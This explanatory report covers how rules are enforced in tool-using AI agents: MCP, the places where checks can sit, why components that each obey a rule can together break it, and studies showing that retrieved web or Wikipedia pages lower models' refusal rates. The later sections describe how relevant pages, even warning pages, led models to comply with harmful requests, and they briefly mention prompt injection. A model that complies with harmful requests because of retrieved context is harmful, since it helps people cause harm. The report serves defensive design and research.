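# Enforcing constraints across tool-using AI systems and external data sources

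## What a tool-using AI system is and where its rules are enforced

A tool-using AI system is a language model connected to other software, so it can search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or send a message as well as produce text. Companies use these systems, often called agents, for office work, customer service and programming. One firm usually supplies the model, another may build the application around it, and the data comes from several more. The whole system must follow the rules of its operator, the organisation that deploys it and answers for its use, but most of the suppliers built their parts without knowing those rules.

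### The model and what goes into it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing and then trains it further to follow instructions. This later stage includes refusal training, in which the developer gives the model examples of requests it should decline, such as for help making a weapon, and adjusts it until it declines those and similar ones. The results of training are stored in the model's numerical weights, which are normally the same for every customer.

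In use, the model works from those weights and the input it receives with each request. The input usually opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator writes and the user does not normally see. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* uses the term "developer message" for much the same thing. The user's message and any earlier conversation come after these instructions.

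In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request, often by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, and copies the best matches into the model's input before it answers. This lets a company use a general model with its own handbook or case files without retraining the model. The passages reach the model as text, alongside the system prompt and the user's words.

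A tool call is a structured request from the model. Other software executes it and returns the result to the model. The application's developer describes each tool in advance by giving its name, its purpose, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's software inserts these descriptions into the system message, so the model receives them as text. The model never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*; code belonging to the operator or to the model's supplier executes the request. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division of work.

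### One request, from question to answer

A company might give its recruiters an AI assistant that works with five sources and services, each with a different relationship to the company.

| Part | Who controls it | What passes between it and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Applications inbox | The company, though applicants write the contents | Letters and CVs come in |
| Staff database | The company's personnel department | Queries go out; staff records, including salaries, come in |
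| Web search | An outside supplier | Search terms go out; pages by unknown authors come in |
| Scoring service | An outside vendor | Application data goes out; a score comes in |
| Email | The company, though recipients may be anywhere | Messages go out |

A recruiter has an application open and types, "Has this person worked for us before, and in which team?" The system then takes these steps.

1. The application assembles the input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the application letter and the question, and sends it to the model.
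2. The model returns a tool call. It names the staff-database tool and gives the applicant's name as the argument. A marker in the reply tells the application that this is a request to run something and that no final answer has come yet.
3. The application extracts the argument and queries the database, using credentials that the operator gave it. The model has no access to the code that does this.
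4. The application sends the model a new request, which contains everything from the first one plus the tool call and the record that came back.
5. The model either emits another tool call, which returns the process to step 3, or writes the answer for the recruiter.

The fourth step matters for confidentiality. If the database returns the whole staff record when the question needs only the team, the person's old salary enters the model's input and normally stays there for the rest of the conversation.

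Some tools bypass the operator's code, including web search, page fetching and code execution, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. One request from the application can trigger several searches, and the application usually receives a record of what ran only when the finished response arrives. It receives the record earlier if the server's tool loop pauses at its iteration limit or if the model also calls one of the operator's tools in the same turn. An operator that wants to check search terms before they are sent will generally need a search tool that its own code runs.

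### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is software that links an AI application to a data source. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and source. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) describes MCP as an agreed messaging pattern and transport format. The current specification is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

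Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application, which holds the conversation, manages permissions and enforces security policy. Inside the host, a separate client connects to each server, and the servers provide the tools and data. The recruiting assistant would reach the staff database and the scoring service through separate servers.

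The protocol standardizes the messages between client and server. A client sends one message to list the available tools and another to call one of them, and the server replies with a result or an error. The current edition no longer keeps a session between calls, so each request must be self-contained. A server that needs to connect two calls can issue an identifier, which the model passes back later. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, warns that on a server with user authentication, such an identifier does not itself grant access. The server should check the caller's authority every time.

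The specification is much looser about what the parties may do with the traffic. It distinguishes MUST, an absolute requirement, from SHOULD, which allows exceptions for good reason. Servers MUST validate the inputs to their tools, implement "proper access controls", limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. The implementer decides which people may read which records. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before a call, check results and keep a log. There SHOULD also be a person who can deny a tool call. A draft overview of the same edition from the Model Context Protocol project says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives these key words their formal force only in capitals. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce such principles. An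 assistant can therefore send emails without ever asking the user and still exchange valid MCP messages.

A server may also attach annotations to its tools, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. Clients MUST treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) points out that a server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running code in a sealed-off environment) to anyone who needs a guarantee. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes gaps in the protocol as a whole that implementers have to close before security-critical use. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging among them.

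### Five places to check a rule

A constraint is a rule the whole system must obey, such as a safety limit, a fairness requirement, a confidentiality duty or a business rule. An enforcement point is a place where someone or something checks that rule. The five enforcement points in a tool-using AI system are the model's training, its prompt, a filter, the tool boundary and the source. They differ mainly in what information is available at each, which depends on the system's trust boundaries, the lines across which data or requests pass between parts with different owners, rules or reliability. Ownership alone does not determine where these boundaries are, since strangers write everything in the applications inbox even though the company owns it.

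Training is the only one of the five that stays with the model in every application. The developer trains the model before release and for all customers at once, so training suits rules that hold nearly everywhere. It cannot account for one company's policies or for who may read a particular file. It also guarantees nothing in a given case, because it only makes some outputs much less likely than others.

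Operators usually put their own rules in the system prompt. OpenAI advises developers to describe there when to use each tool and when not to. The model reads these instructions along with the conversation and the retrieved documents, so the prompt is well suited to rules that depend on what the text means. But the model may misread a rule, or may follow contrary text that someone has planted in a document, which is known as prompt injection. The prompt also governs only the model, since the mail server and the scoring vendor ordinarily do not receive a copy.

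A filter is software that examines text entering or leaving the model and blocks anything that matches a pattern or that a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) marks as forbidden. The operator can change the filter without changing the model, and it works the same way on every message. However, it examines only the text that passes through it. A filter on the final answer has no access to earlier tool calls, and a filter cannot determine from a number alone which database the number came from.

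At the tool boundary, code stands between the model's request and its execution. This code can check the tool's name, the arguments and the account in use. If it blocks the call, the action does not happen, whatever the model wrote. The check may be an approval setting like the one in OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling*, which can pause an MCP call until the developer approves it, or a policy engine, software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each call by fixed rules. The code does not have access to the reason for the call. It also cannot determine where the words in the arguments came from, unless the data carries labels stating how far to trust it and who may read it. A schema check can confirm that the recipient field contains an address, but not whether that recipient may have the contents.

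Some checks at this boundary use even less information. The current version of MCP puts the tool's name in the header of each web request so that a gateway can authorise the call without opening the message, according to the July release announcement on the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026). Such a gateway could block the assistant from using email at all, but it would have to read the message body to distinguish between recipients, unless the server had marked the recipient argument for the client to copy into a header too. The specification advises server developers against marking sensitive values this way.

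The last enforcement point is the source, where the source owner, the person or organisation that controls it, decides who may use it. A database can refuse a query or leave out a column, which protects the data even from a badly built application. But if the assistant logs in with one powerful account on behalf of all recruiters, the database cannot distinguish between them. MCP also, by design, keeps the full conversation with the host and sends a server only what it needs. This is good for privacy, but it means the source does not receive the purpose of a query. Once a record has left the source, the source can no longer control it.

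### Three rules for the recruiting assistant

The company sets three constraints for its assistant: treat applicants equally, keep salary data inside the company, and reject nobody until a person has reviewed the case. The operator writes all three into the system prompt, but the rest of the system enforces them only in places.

The equal treatment rule is the hardest to assign to any one part of the system. Refusal training may well lead the model to decline an order to discard applicants of one nationality, but the rule also requires that two people of equal merit be treated alike. The inbox, the staff database and the email tool handle items one at a time and contain no rule about fairness. The search service ranks pages by its own criteria, and may return a great deal about one applicant and nothing about another. The scoring vendor may have tested its scores for bias, but by its own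 definition, on its own data, and without knowing what cut-off the company applies. A filter that checks a single rejection letter can't detect unequal treatment. Exposing a breach requires comparing many applicants, and somebody has to collect the records for that.

The facts needed to enforce a rule about salary data are held in different places. The staff database has a salary column and a list of accounts that may read it, but no record of where a figure goes next. The email tool has the recipient's address and can distinguish internal addresses from external ones, but it receives the message as plain text, in which 62,000 could be a salary or a budget. Only the model's input contains both the figure's origin and its destination. Salaries can also leave the company through a web search, for example if the model looks up typical pay rises for a named analyst on 62,000 and includes those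 details in the search terms. If an outside supplier hosts the model, every salary in the input has already crossed a trust boundary, and the company has to decide whether its rule permits that.

The rule on rejections concerns a step outside the software, in which a recruiter reads a file and makes a decision. The model cannot observe this step and has at most some text saying that it happened. An ordinary email tool accepts a recipient, a subject and a body, with no field to mark a message as a rejection or record who reviewed the case. The scoring service returns 31 out of 100 but has no rule about what should follow. A confirmation prompt before sending does involve a person, but approving an email involves much less than reviewing an application. A rejection can also happen without an email. If a recruiter asks for the ten best of two hundred applications, the other 190 may go unread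 without the system sending any message that a check could stop.

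## Why parts that each obey a rule can form a system that breaks it

The gaps in the recruiting assistant's three rules all have the same cause, which can arise without a faulty component or an attacker.

1. An operator enforces a constraint at a particular point, such as a filter or the tool boundary.
2. The mechanism at that point judges only what passes through it, in the forms its builder provided for.
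3. In a tool-using system, data also enters and leaves by other routes or in other forms.
4. So the system can break the constraint while every mechanism in it works as designed.

Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks any outgoing email containing a sum of money. The staff database stores pay as a grade, and a public web page lists the salary for each grade. If the assistant emails an outsider that an analyst is on grade G7, the outsider can look up her salary. The email contains no sum of money, so the filter lets it through, and the database returned the grade to an account authorized to read it.

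Almost by definition, a mechanism can check only what reaches it. Whether data has other routes is an empirical question for each system. This shows only that a breach can happen, not how often it does.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), shows that monitors working in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so a run can continue only if it satisfies all of them. But the conjunction may still not guarantee the rule the operator wanted. For example, "only authorised accounts read staff records" and "no email contains a sum of money" do not together imply "no outsider learns a salary".

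*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can each be incapable of reaching a forbidden goal and still reach it together. The smallest case needs only three capabilities. For example, disclosing salaries to outsiders requires both the ability to read salaries and the ability to email outsiders. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another cannot represent a step that needs two at once, so a review based on it would miss the problem. The proof shows that testing components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole, though it does not measure how often real systems fail. An operator can prevent the disclosure by removing one of the two capabilities, for instance by limiting the email tool to internal addresses, but this makes the assistant less useful.

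Harm can also occur when no secret is involved. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel and a cab. This routine task becomes dangerous if the hotel is in an unsafe neighbourhood and the traveller arrives late at night.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no general method can prove a complete system safe before it is used. In their model, the agent reads its context, asks a computer to run a program, and adds the result to the context before choosing again. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and requests a dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. Determining whether this agent is unsafe requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Limiting memory and running time makes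 the question computable, but it remains intractable in general. These are worst-case results about all possible agents, so an operator may still be able to prove a particular simple system safe. An operator can also avoid the need for prediction by forbidding more than is strictly necessary, for example with a gateway that refuses all outgoing email.

### Would one check on the final output be enough?

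For some rules, the operator needs only one strong check at the exit, because anything harmful has to leave the system somewhere. If the rule is that no letter may contain an insult, the letter contains everything required to check it, and using a single check avoids gaps in responsibility between several owners.

A tool-using system, however, produces many kinds of output, including search terms and database queries. Even checking all of them would not enforce rules about how an output was produced. For example, an assistant may have chosen a shortlist of ten names from work samples, or from scores that the vendor calculated partly from the applicants' ages. Both methods can produce the same ten names, but the equal treatment rule permits only the first. Likewise, a rejection letter reads the same whether or not a recruiter reviewed the file. No examiner, however capable, can tell such cases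 apart from the text alone, because the texts are identical.

A final check could decide such cases if it also received the trace, the ordered record of the run. The check would then depend on other parts of the system to record the right facts completely and accurately. Even the full trace of one run is not enough to check for equal treatment, which requires comparing runs.

### What the fairness theorems prove

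Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied systems built from decision procedures that are each fair in isolation. Their main definition is individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances. A metric D assigns every pair of people a distance from 0 to 1, according to how much they differ for the task at hand. For a yes-or-no decision in which person u has probability p(u) of a yes, the procedure is individually fair if, for every two people u and v,

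|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

Two people at distance 0 must therefore have exactly the same chance. The theorems take the metric as given, although in practice most of the moral disagreement would be about which metric to choose.

Dwork and Ilvento's first theorem concerns tasks that compete for the same people. For example, suppose a web page has room for one advertisement, and a household-goods firm outbids an employer whenever both want the space. Two users are equally suited to the job, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The goods firm bids for the first user with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, which is fair by its own metric if the first is much more likely to buy. The first user then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem states that for any two tasks with nontrivial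 metrics, some pair of fair procedures becomes unfair when combined like this, whatever rule decides which task wins. Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick one task at random, then run only that task's procedure. This preserves fairness but shows fewer advertisements.

The second theorem covers several chances at the same outcome, such as admission to at least one college. Suppose two students are at distance 0.1, and each of two colleges admits the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Each college is fair on its own, but the students' chances of at least one admission are 0.19 and 0.36, a gap of 0.17, which is more than the metric allows. If everyone already has at least an even chance of one acceptance, adding another fair college that admits each applicant with probability of at least one half does not make the system unfair.

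Dwork and Ilvento also examine group fairness, using a definition called conditional parity, which requires the distribution of outcomes among people with the same qualification to be the same for every group. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while in the other group half have a 0.5 chance and half are certain to be accepted. Both groups average 0.75. If everyone applies twice, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second. The groups no longer have parity, even though all the individuals' chances have moved closer together. Parts that look unfair can also form a fair system, so testing the parts alone can't show whether the system is fair.

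Hiring usually happens in stages. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with a different definition of fairness. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of a positive decision. The paper's variant, (1+ε)-equal opportunity, requires that a qualified minority applicant have at least 1+ε times the chance of a qualified majority applicant, to compensate for existing bias. If the first stage has the factor 1+ε and the second 1+δ, the factor for the whole process is (1+ε)(1+δ). In the paper's example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. Making minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview raises the expected number of minority hires from 0.2 to 0.5. Applying the same factor at the hiring stage instead gives the same result.

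The multiplication works only if the first stage is fair to people who are qualified for the job. A company may instead choose whom to interview by how polished their CVs are. Say two groups each have ten people who could do the job well. All ten in one group have a polished CV, but only five do in the other group, which had less guidance. The company interviews everyone with a polished CV and hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own measure of qualification, yet the company hires ten people from one group and five from the other. A scoring vendor that tests its scores against its own idea of a good application could cause the same problem.

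### The promotion example

The result can be worse when the second stage compares people with others who passed the first. Suppose a company hires ten people from group A and ten from group B, all equally able. It pairs each hire from group A with a weaker colleague and each hire from group B with a stronger one. A year later it promotes the better of each pair, so the promotion rate is 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

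The hiring looks fair because equally able people had equal chances, and the promotions look fair because nobody lost out to a weaker colleague. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) call the second-stage requirement intra-cohort individual fairness. A cohort is the group selected together, here a pair, and the scores of any two people in it may differ by no more than the distance between those people. The new employees from A and B are never in the same pair, so this definition doesn't limit how much their scores can differ.

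Always promoting the better colleague meets the definition only if the metric puts the two at the maximum distance, 1. Suppose instead that ability is scored from 0 to 1, with the new employees at 0.5 and their colleagues at 0 or 1. The distance within each pair is then 0.5, so the company could give the better colleague at most a 75% chance of promotion and the other 25%. Group A's expected promotion rate would be 75% and group B's 25%, still a large gap between equally able people.

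Dwork and colleagues prove that two such stages can produce arbitrary unfairness. For example, the first stage could divide everyone into teams and select one team at random, so that each person has the same chance of selection. The second stage could then give every member of the selected team a score of 1 if it is one particular team and 0 if it is any other. Each stage treats the people within its scope identically, but a person on that particular team scores 1 when selected, while an identical person on another team scores 0. By contrast, unfairness grows only gradually when fair decisions on the same task are repeated or chained.

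The paper also claims that audits comparing average team quality or average scores can miss the problem. In the promotion example, the hiring rates match and every pair produces exactly one promotion. An auditor who compared the average ability of the pairs would notice that group B's are stronger. But a company that wanted to hide its bias could pair each minority member with a slightly better majority member. Both groups would then be in the same teams, so their team averages would match, but minority members would almost never be promoted.

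Good intentions can have a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, a company puts talented minority employees on the same team for mutual support and spreads talented majority employees across the others. In a sample calculation with two teams, an employee rated 0.8 receives 35 from a bonus pool of 100 on the stronger team, and an equally rated employee receives 57 on the weaker one. If the company instead gives everyone on a team an equal bonus based on the team's average, the first employee receives 60 and the second 40. The better team to be on therefore depends on the pay rule, which the people forming the teams may not know.

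Testing the entire pipeline would expose the disparity in the promotion example, but it would give the designer of a single stage little guidance, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever a policy changed. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose making the first stage robust to a known range of later rules, by giving similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of cohort. If the company drew the colleagues by lot, members of both groups would have an expected promotion rate of 50%. The designers of the first stage need only a description of what later stages may do, although for some ranges of rules no robust selection exists. A search service and a model that chooses among the candidates it returns also form such a pipeline, and how much bias this adds has to be measured.

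### Rules for one run and rules for many

Computer-security research explains why no single file could reveal the unequal promotion rates. Schneider studied execution monitors, which observe a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls belong to this class, and so does a policy engine that relies only on the calls it has observed. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only under three conditions:

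- The policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- A run that has broken the policy cannot make up for it later.
- Every breach becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, a technical term that covers any rule of the form "this bad thing never happens".

"Never email salary data to an outside address" is such a rule. Schneider gives the example of a two-state monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a file. For the recruiting assistant, the monitor would start in the state "no salary read" and move to "salary read" when the database returns a salary. It would then block every email to an outside address. This is stricter than the rule requires, because it would also block a harmless interview invitation. A more precise monitor needs labels that follow the salary data through the system,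 as data-flow policies do.

For rules of this kind, the operator should put a check before the action that can block any violation. The check has to cover every way of sending data, including search terms and requests to the scoring service, or it will enforce a narrower rule than the written one. It must also be able to stop the action, which it usually cannot do with searches that run on a supplier's servers. Some rules cannot be enforced this way wherever the check is placed. Schneider points out that no monitor can enforce a limit in seconds on how long someone waits, because it cannot stop time. A rule such as "Answer every applicant within thirty days" therefore needs a scheduler and reminders, since blocking actions will not produce an answer.

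Other rules concern how runs relate to each other. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, and so a set of sets of runs. One of their examples limits the mean response time over all runs, so a slow response may be acceptable if enough others are fast. A rule requiring equal selection rates is similar, because whether one rejection is acceptable depends on what happened to other applicants.

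Non-interference is a hyperproperty requiring that removing the secret inputs make no difference to what people without clearance observe. Applied strictly to salaries, it means that outsiders must receive the same emails whether or not the assistant has read any salary records. If an applicant asks for 70,000 and the assistant declines because her future colleagues earn less, the email passes the rule about emailing because it contains no salary data. It still breaks non-interference, because different records would have led to a different reply. The email alone does not reveal this, so a tester has to run the same request with different salary records and compare the results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester must also hold the random choices fixed. Franco and Gershenson note that treating those choices as an extra input makes this possible.

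A single pair of differing emails shows that the salaries influenced them, but matching pairs, however many, cannot prove that the salaries never will. It is more reliable to have a separate model write the outside emails without access to salary data or anything derived from it. The drawback is that this model cannot tailor an offer to the pay of existing staff.

Adding restrictions can also break a rule about many runs, which never happens with a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the range of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If the first two options are removed, the program always outputs the secret, even though every output it gives was already possible. An operator should therefore repeat its tests for non-interference and fairness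 after adding a filter or tightening a permission.

Some breaches that span several runs are easier to catch. Suppose a manager may see team totals but not individual salaries. In one conversation the assistant tells him that a team of five costs 310,000, and in another that the team without its analyst costs 248,000. Each answer is permitted, but the difference between them is the analyst's salary of 62,000. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar rule, that a system must never output all the shares of a divided secret across its runs. They prove that if a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a breach, the rule can be turned into an ordinary safety property of that many copies of the system running side by side. In practice, the operator can have the monitor store earlier answers across conversations.

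A monitor has no such moment to intervene when the rule is equal selection rates, because later decisions could still close any gap. If it tried to equalize the rates by blocking the next rejection of someone from one group, an applicant's chances would depend on when she applied. The operator instead has to choose a period and a tolerance, record outcomes and qualifications by group, and compare them at the end of the period. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the operator can reopen cases and change the cut-off or the scoring service.

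## How retrieval makes models answer requests they would otherwise refuse

A model may refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer it when the input also includes a few retrieved documents. This can happen without an attacker, even when the documents contain nothing harmful. An operator can therefore test the model and the document collection separately, find both safe, and still deploy a system that gives unsafe answers.

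*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. The effect varies a great deal between models, and Llama's low rate without retrieval did not predict its rate with retrieval.

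### Most of the unsafe answers followed safe documents

One might expect the documents to be at fault, since an encyclopedia has articles on weapons, drugs and fraud. For Llama-3-8B they account for only a small part of the increase. The retrieved set was safe for 94.7% of the questions, and the model answered 7.9% of those unsafely. The set was unsafe for the other 5.3%, and there the model gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time. Together these make up the overall rate:

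0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

About 82% of the unsafe answers therefore followed safe documents (roughly 420, compared with 90 after unsafe documents). Unsafe document sets were associated with four times the risk of an unsafe answer, but they were rare.

A perfect document filter would not have helped much. If it had replaced every unsafe passage with a safe one, and the rate for the affected questions had then matched the rate for the rest, the overall rate would have fallen from 9.2% to 7.9%, still 26 times the rate without retrieval. Even this estimate may overstate the filter's benefit, because the model might have been more willing to answer the affected questions even without the unsafe documents.

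Gemma, a family of open models from Google, looked safer with retrieval than it probably is. A model that often replies that the passages do not contain the answer will score well on this kind of test, whether or not it recognised the request as harmful. To tell whether it did, a tester also has to ask harmless questions whose answers are in the passages. A model that fails to answer those as well is bad at using documents, and its apparent safety may disappear when its developer fixes that.

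### Wikipedia compared with the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked whether wider access makes the problem worse. They tested four small open models (Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-4B and Mistral0.3-7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each model worked without retrieval, then with a Wikipedia search tool, and then as a web agent that wrote its own queries, opened pages and summarised them. The researchers built two web agents, one with the Agno software framework and one with AutoGen.

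Two of the four tests consisted of harmful requests. The other two tested for bias with questions that invite a stereotyped assumption, such as one about age and memory. A separate model, Prometheus, graded the answers. Its bias score runs from 1 to 5, with lower scores for more stereotyped answers.

The table shows averages of the published results for the five models. The refusal rates are averaged over all four tests and come from the revised text. The bias scores are averaged over both bias tests and come from the preprint, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025). The preprint gives Qwen the same refusal rates on the two harmfulness tests, but the revised text gives separate rates for the second test, for example 90% without retrieval instead of 96%. The averages use the revised rates.

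| Access | Refusals | Refusals with safety prompt | Bias score | Bias score with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 87% | – | 4.11 | – |
| Wikipedia | 66% | 75% | 3.10 | 3.35 |
| Open web (Agno) | 63% | 72% | 3.14 | 3.46 |
| Open web (AutoGen) | 64% | 77% | 3.03 | 3.42 |

Giving a model access to Wikipedia lowers the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, and moving from Wikipedia to the open web lowers it by only two or three more. Yu and colleagues describe a consistent decline as access widens, but their averages support a narrower claim, that any retrieval reduces refusals. An operator shouldn't expect a curated encyclopedia to be much safer than a search engine in this respect.

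Results also varied widely across models and tests, which the averages don't show. LLaMA's refusal rate on the first bias test fell from 80% to 50% with Wikipedia and to about 45% with the web agents. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of requests on the first harmfulness test without retrieval, and between 85% and 89% with it. Gemma's score on the first bias test fell the most of any bias score, from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia, and fell less with the open web. GPT-4o-mini's score on the second bias test fell only from 3.33 to around 3. Factors outside the model, including the ranking of search results, can also bias answers.

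Yu and colleagues also tested copies of the open models altered to remove the internal features that produce refusals. On the first bias test, the altered LLaMA refused 74% of the time, more often than the ordinary LLaMA with any kind of retrieval. The researchers conclude that retrieval agents often behave less safely than uncensored models, but this conclusion depends heavily on how well the alteration worked. The altered Mistral still refused 93% of the time on that test, so it was still largely censored, while the altered Qwen refused 13% of the time, far less often than any Qwen agent. On both harmfulness tests, the altered copy of each model refused least often.

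Removing retrieval would avoid the problem but make the answers worse. On a set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles, LLaMA's average quality score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 with the search tool. Yu and colleagues also report that improving retrieval, through more accurate queries or deeper searches, made little difference to safety.

Their design cannot isolate the cause of the decline, because an agent differs from a bare model in several ways at once. It has documents in its input, a tool to operate, and a framework's instructions about how to work. It also chooses which pages to retrieve, so two runs may use different text.

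### One page, delivered in three ways

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, removed most of these differences by fixing the page in advance. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and stored copies of 1,405 real web pages related to them. They then varied how each copy reached the model, using the same basic safety prompt in every condition. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

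| Condition | How the page reaches the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No page; the model receives only the request | 1.80 |
| Inline | The application pastes the text into the prompt beside the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The model receives the request and an address, and fetches the page with a tool call | 2.66 |
| DEFER | The model fetches the page in one turn and receives the request in the next | 2.44 |

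The averages cover eight open models from five families, with about 3 to 32 billion parameters each. The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the control condition to 47.1% in the agent condition. Every model scored higher as an agent than without a page.

The text accounts for most of this rise. Pasting it into the prompt adds 0.67 to the average score, and having the model fetch it adds another 0.19. The second increase is also less consistent across models, as three of the eight (Qwen2.5-32B, Granite-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) scored slightly lower as agents than with pasted text. Llama's result is hard to interpret because 47% of its outputs as an agent were further tool calls instead of answers.

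The agent condition also included extra instructions on using the tool, including one to be direct and efficient, so wording could explain part of the gap. Nawal and colleagues partly addressed this by wrapping the pasted text in the markers that normally surround a tool result. The agent condition still scored higher in eight of nine models, so the markers alone do not explain the gap, though the instructions still might.

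Nawal and colleagues propose a remedy called DEFER, in which the model first receives a harmless instruction to fetch a page and sees the harmful request only after the page is in the conversation. This lowered the average by 0.22 compared with the agent condition, and seven of the eight models improved. They attribute the difference to a "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page.

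They also tested other explanations. A harmless exchange before the ordinary agent prompt produced only about 35% of the improvement, so an extra turn alone does not fully explain it. Adding more turns between the fetch and the request made little further difference. When they kept two turns but moved the fetch back into the same turn as the request, the scores rose again.

The remedy preserved the models' performance on ordinary trivia questions, but it removed only about a quarter of the increase over the control condition, and all eight models remained above their control scores. It also requires the application to identify the page to fetch before the model receives the request. This is possible when a recruiter already has a document open. When the assistant has to search the web, the search terms normally come from the request, so the application can't easily identify the page beforehand.

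### Pages that warned against the act

The least expected result is that even pages opposing the act raised the models' scores. Nawal and colleagues rated each page's stance from 1, for a page that opposes the act (for instance, with warnings or counterarguments), to 5, for one that directly enables it. In the agent condition, the average score was 2.91 with enabling pages and 2.25 with opposing pages, the latter 25% higher than with no page. Seven of the eight models scored higher with an opposing page than with no page, and the difference was statistically reliable for five of them. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which scored 1.97 with an opposing page and 2.02 with no page.

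In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused outright to answer a request in the violent-threats category when it had no page. It complied fully when given an emergency-response page for fire wardens, which covered only evacuation and incident reporting.

The same thing could happen in recruitment. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant for help screening out applicants who may soon have children. The model declines when it has only the request. With web search, it finds an employment guidance page that explains why such screening is unlawful and what forms it takes. If the model behaves as the test models did, the page makes it more likely to help, even though the guidance is consistent with the company's equal treatment rule.

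### Three explanations

Retrieved documents might supply harmful facts that the model lacked. They might also prompt the model to use knowledge it already has, simply by being on the same subject as the request. Or the model might fetch, read and summarise documents instead of deciding to refuse. More than one of these explanations could be true, and there is more evidence about some than others.

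Harmful facts in the retrieved pages clearly make some difference. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers four times as often after unsafe documents, and the models in the stance test complied more with enabling pages than with opposing ones. The stance comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison of the four conditions, because pages with different stances may also differ in length, authority or vocabulary. Added facts also cannot explain an increase after a page of warnings. When Nawal and colleagues traced the harmful details in such answers, they often could not find them on the page. The answers were more like what the same model writes with its refusals disabled than like the page.

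This points to the model's own knowledge, and a test with irrelevant pages supports that explanation. The researchers kept the request, tool and instructions the same but substituted pages on unrelated subjects. The average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the control score of 1.80. Opposing pages also stopped raising compliance. When the researchers masked the subject's key terms in a warning page but kept its disapproving tone, the model refused again.

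The same result counts against the idea that the task alone stops models from refusing. If fetching a page and answering from it were enough, irrelevant pages should have raised compliance too. But the test isn't conclusive, because a model that must answer from an irrelevant page may reply that the page has nothing on the subject, and so get a low score for a reason unrelated to harm. Gemma's results have the same problem.

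The task also seems to matter, apart from relevance. Yu and colleagues suggested in their preprint that instructions such as "search the web" or "summarize content" steer a model towards completing the task and away from assessing whether it should. The improvement under DEFER fits this account, since the model receives the harmful request only after the fetching is done. The gap between the agent and DEFER conditions was still 0.12 with irrelevant pages, down from 0.22.

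On present evidence, the main cause is most likely the relevance of the retrieved text, with harmful facts and the model's tendency to continue a task it has started also contributing. This is awkward for operators, because a search tool that returned only irrelevant pages would preserve the refusals but be useless.
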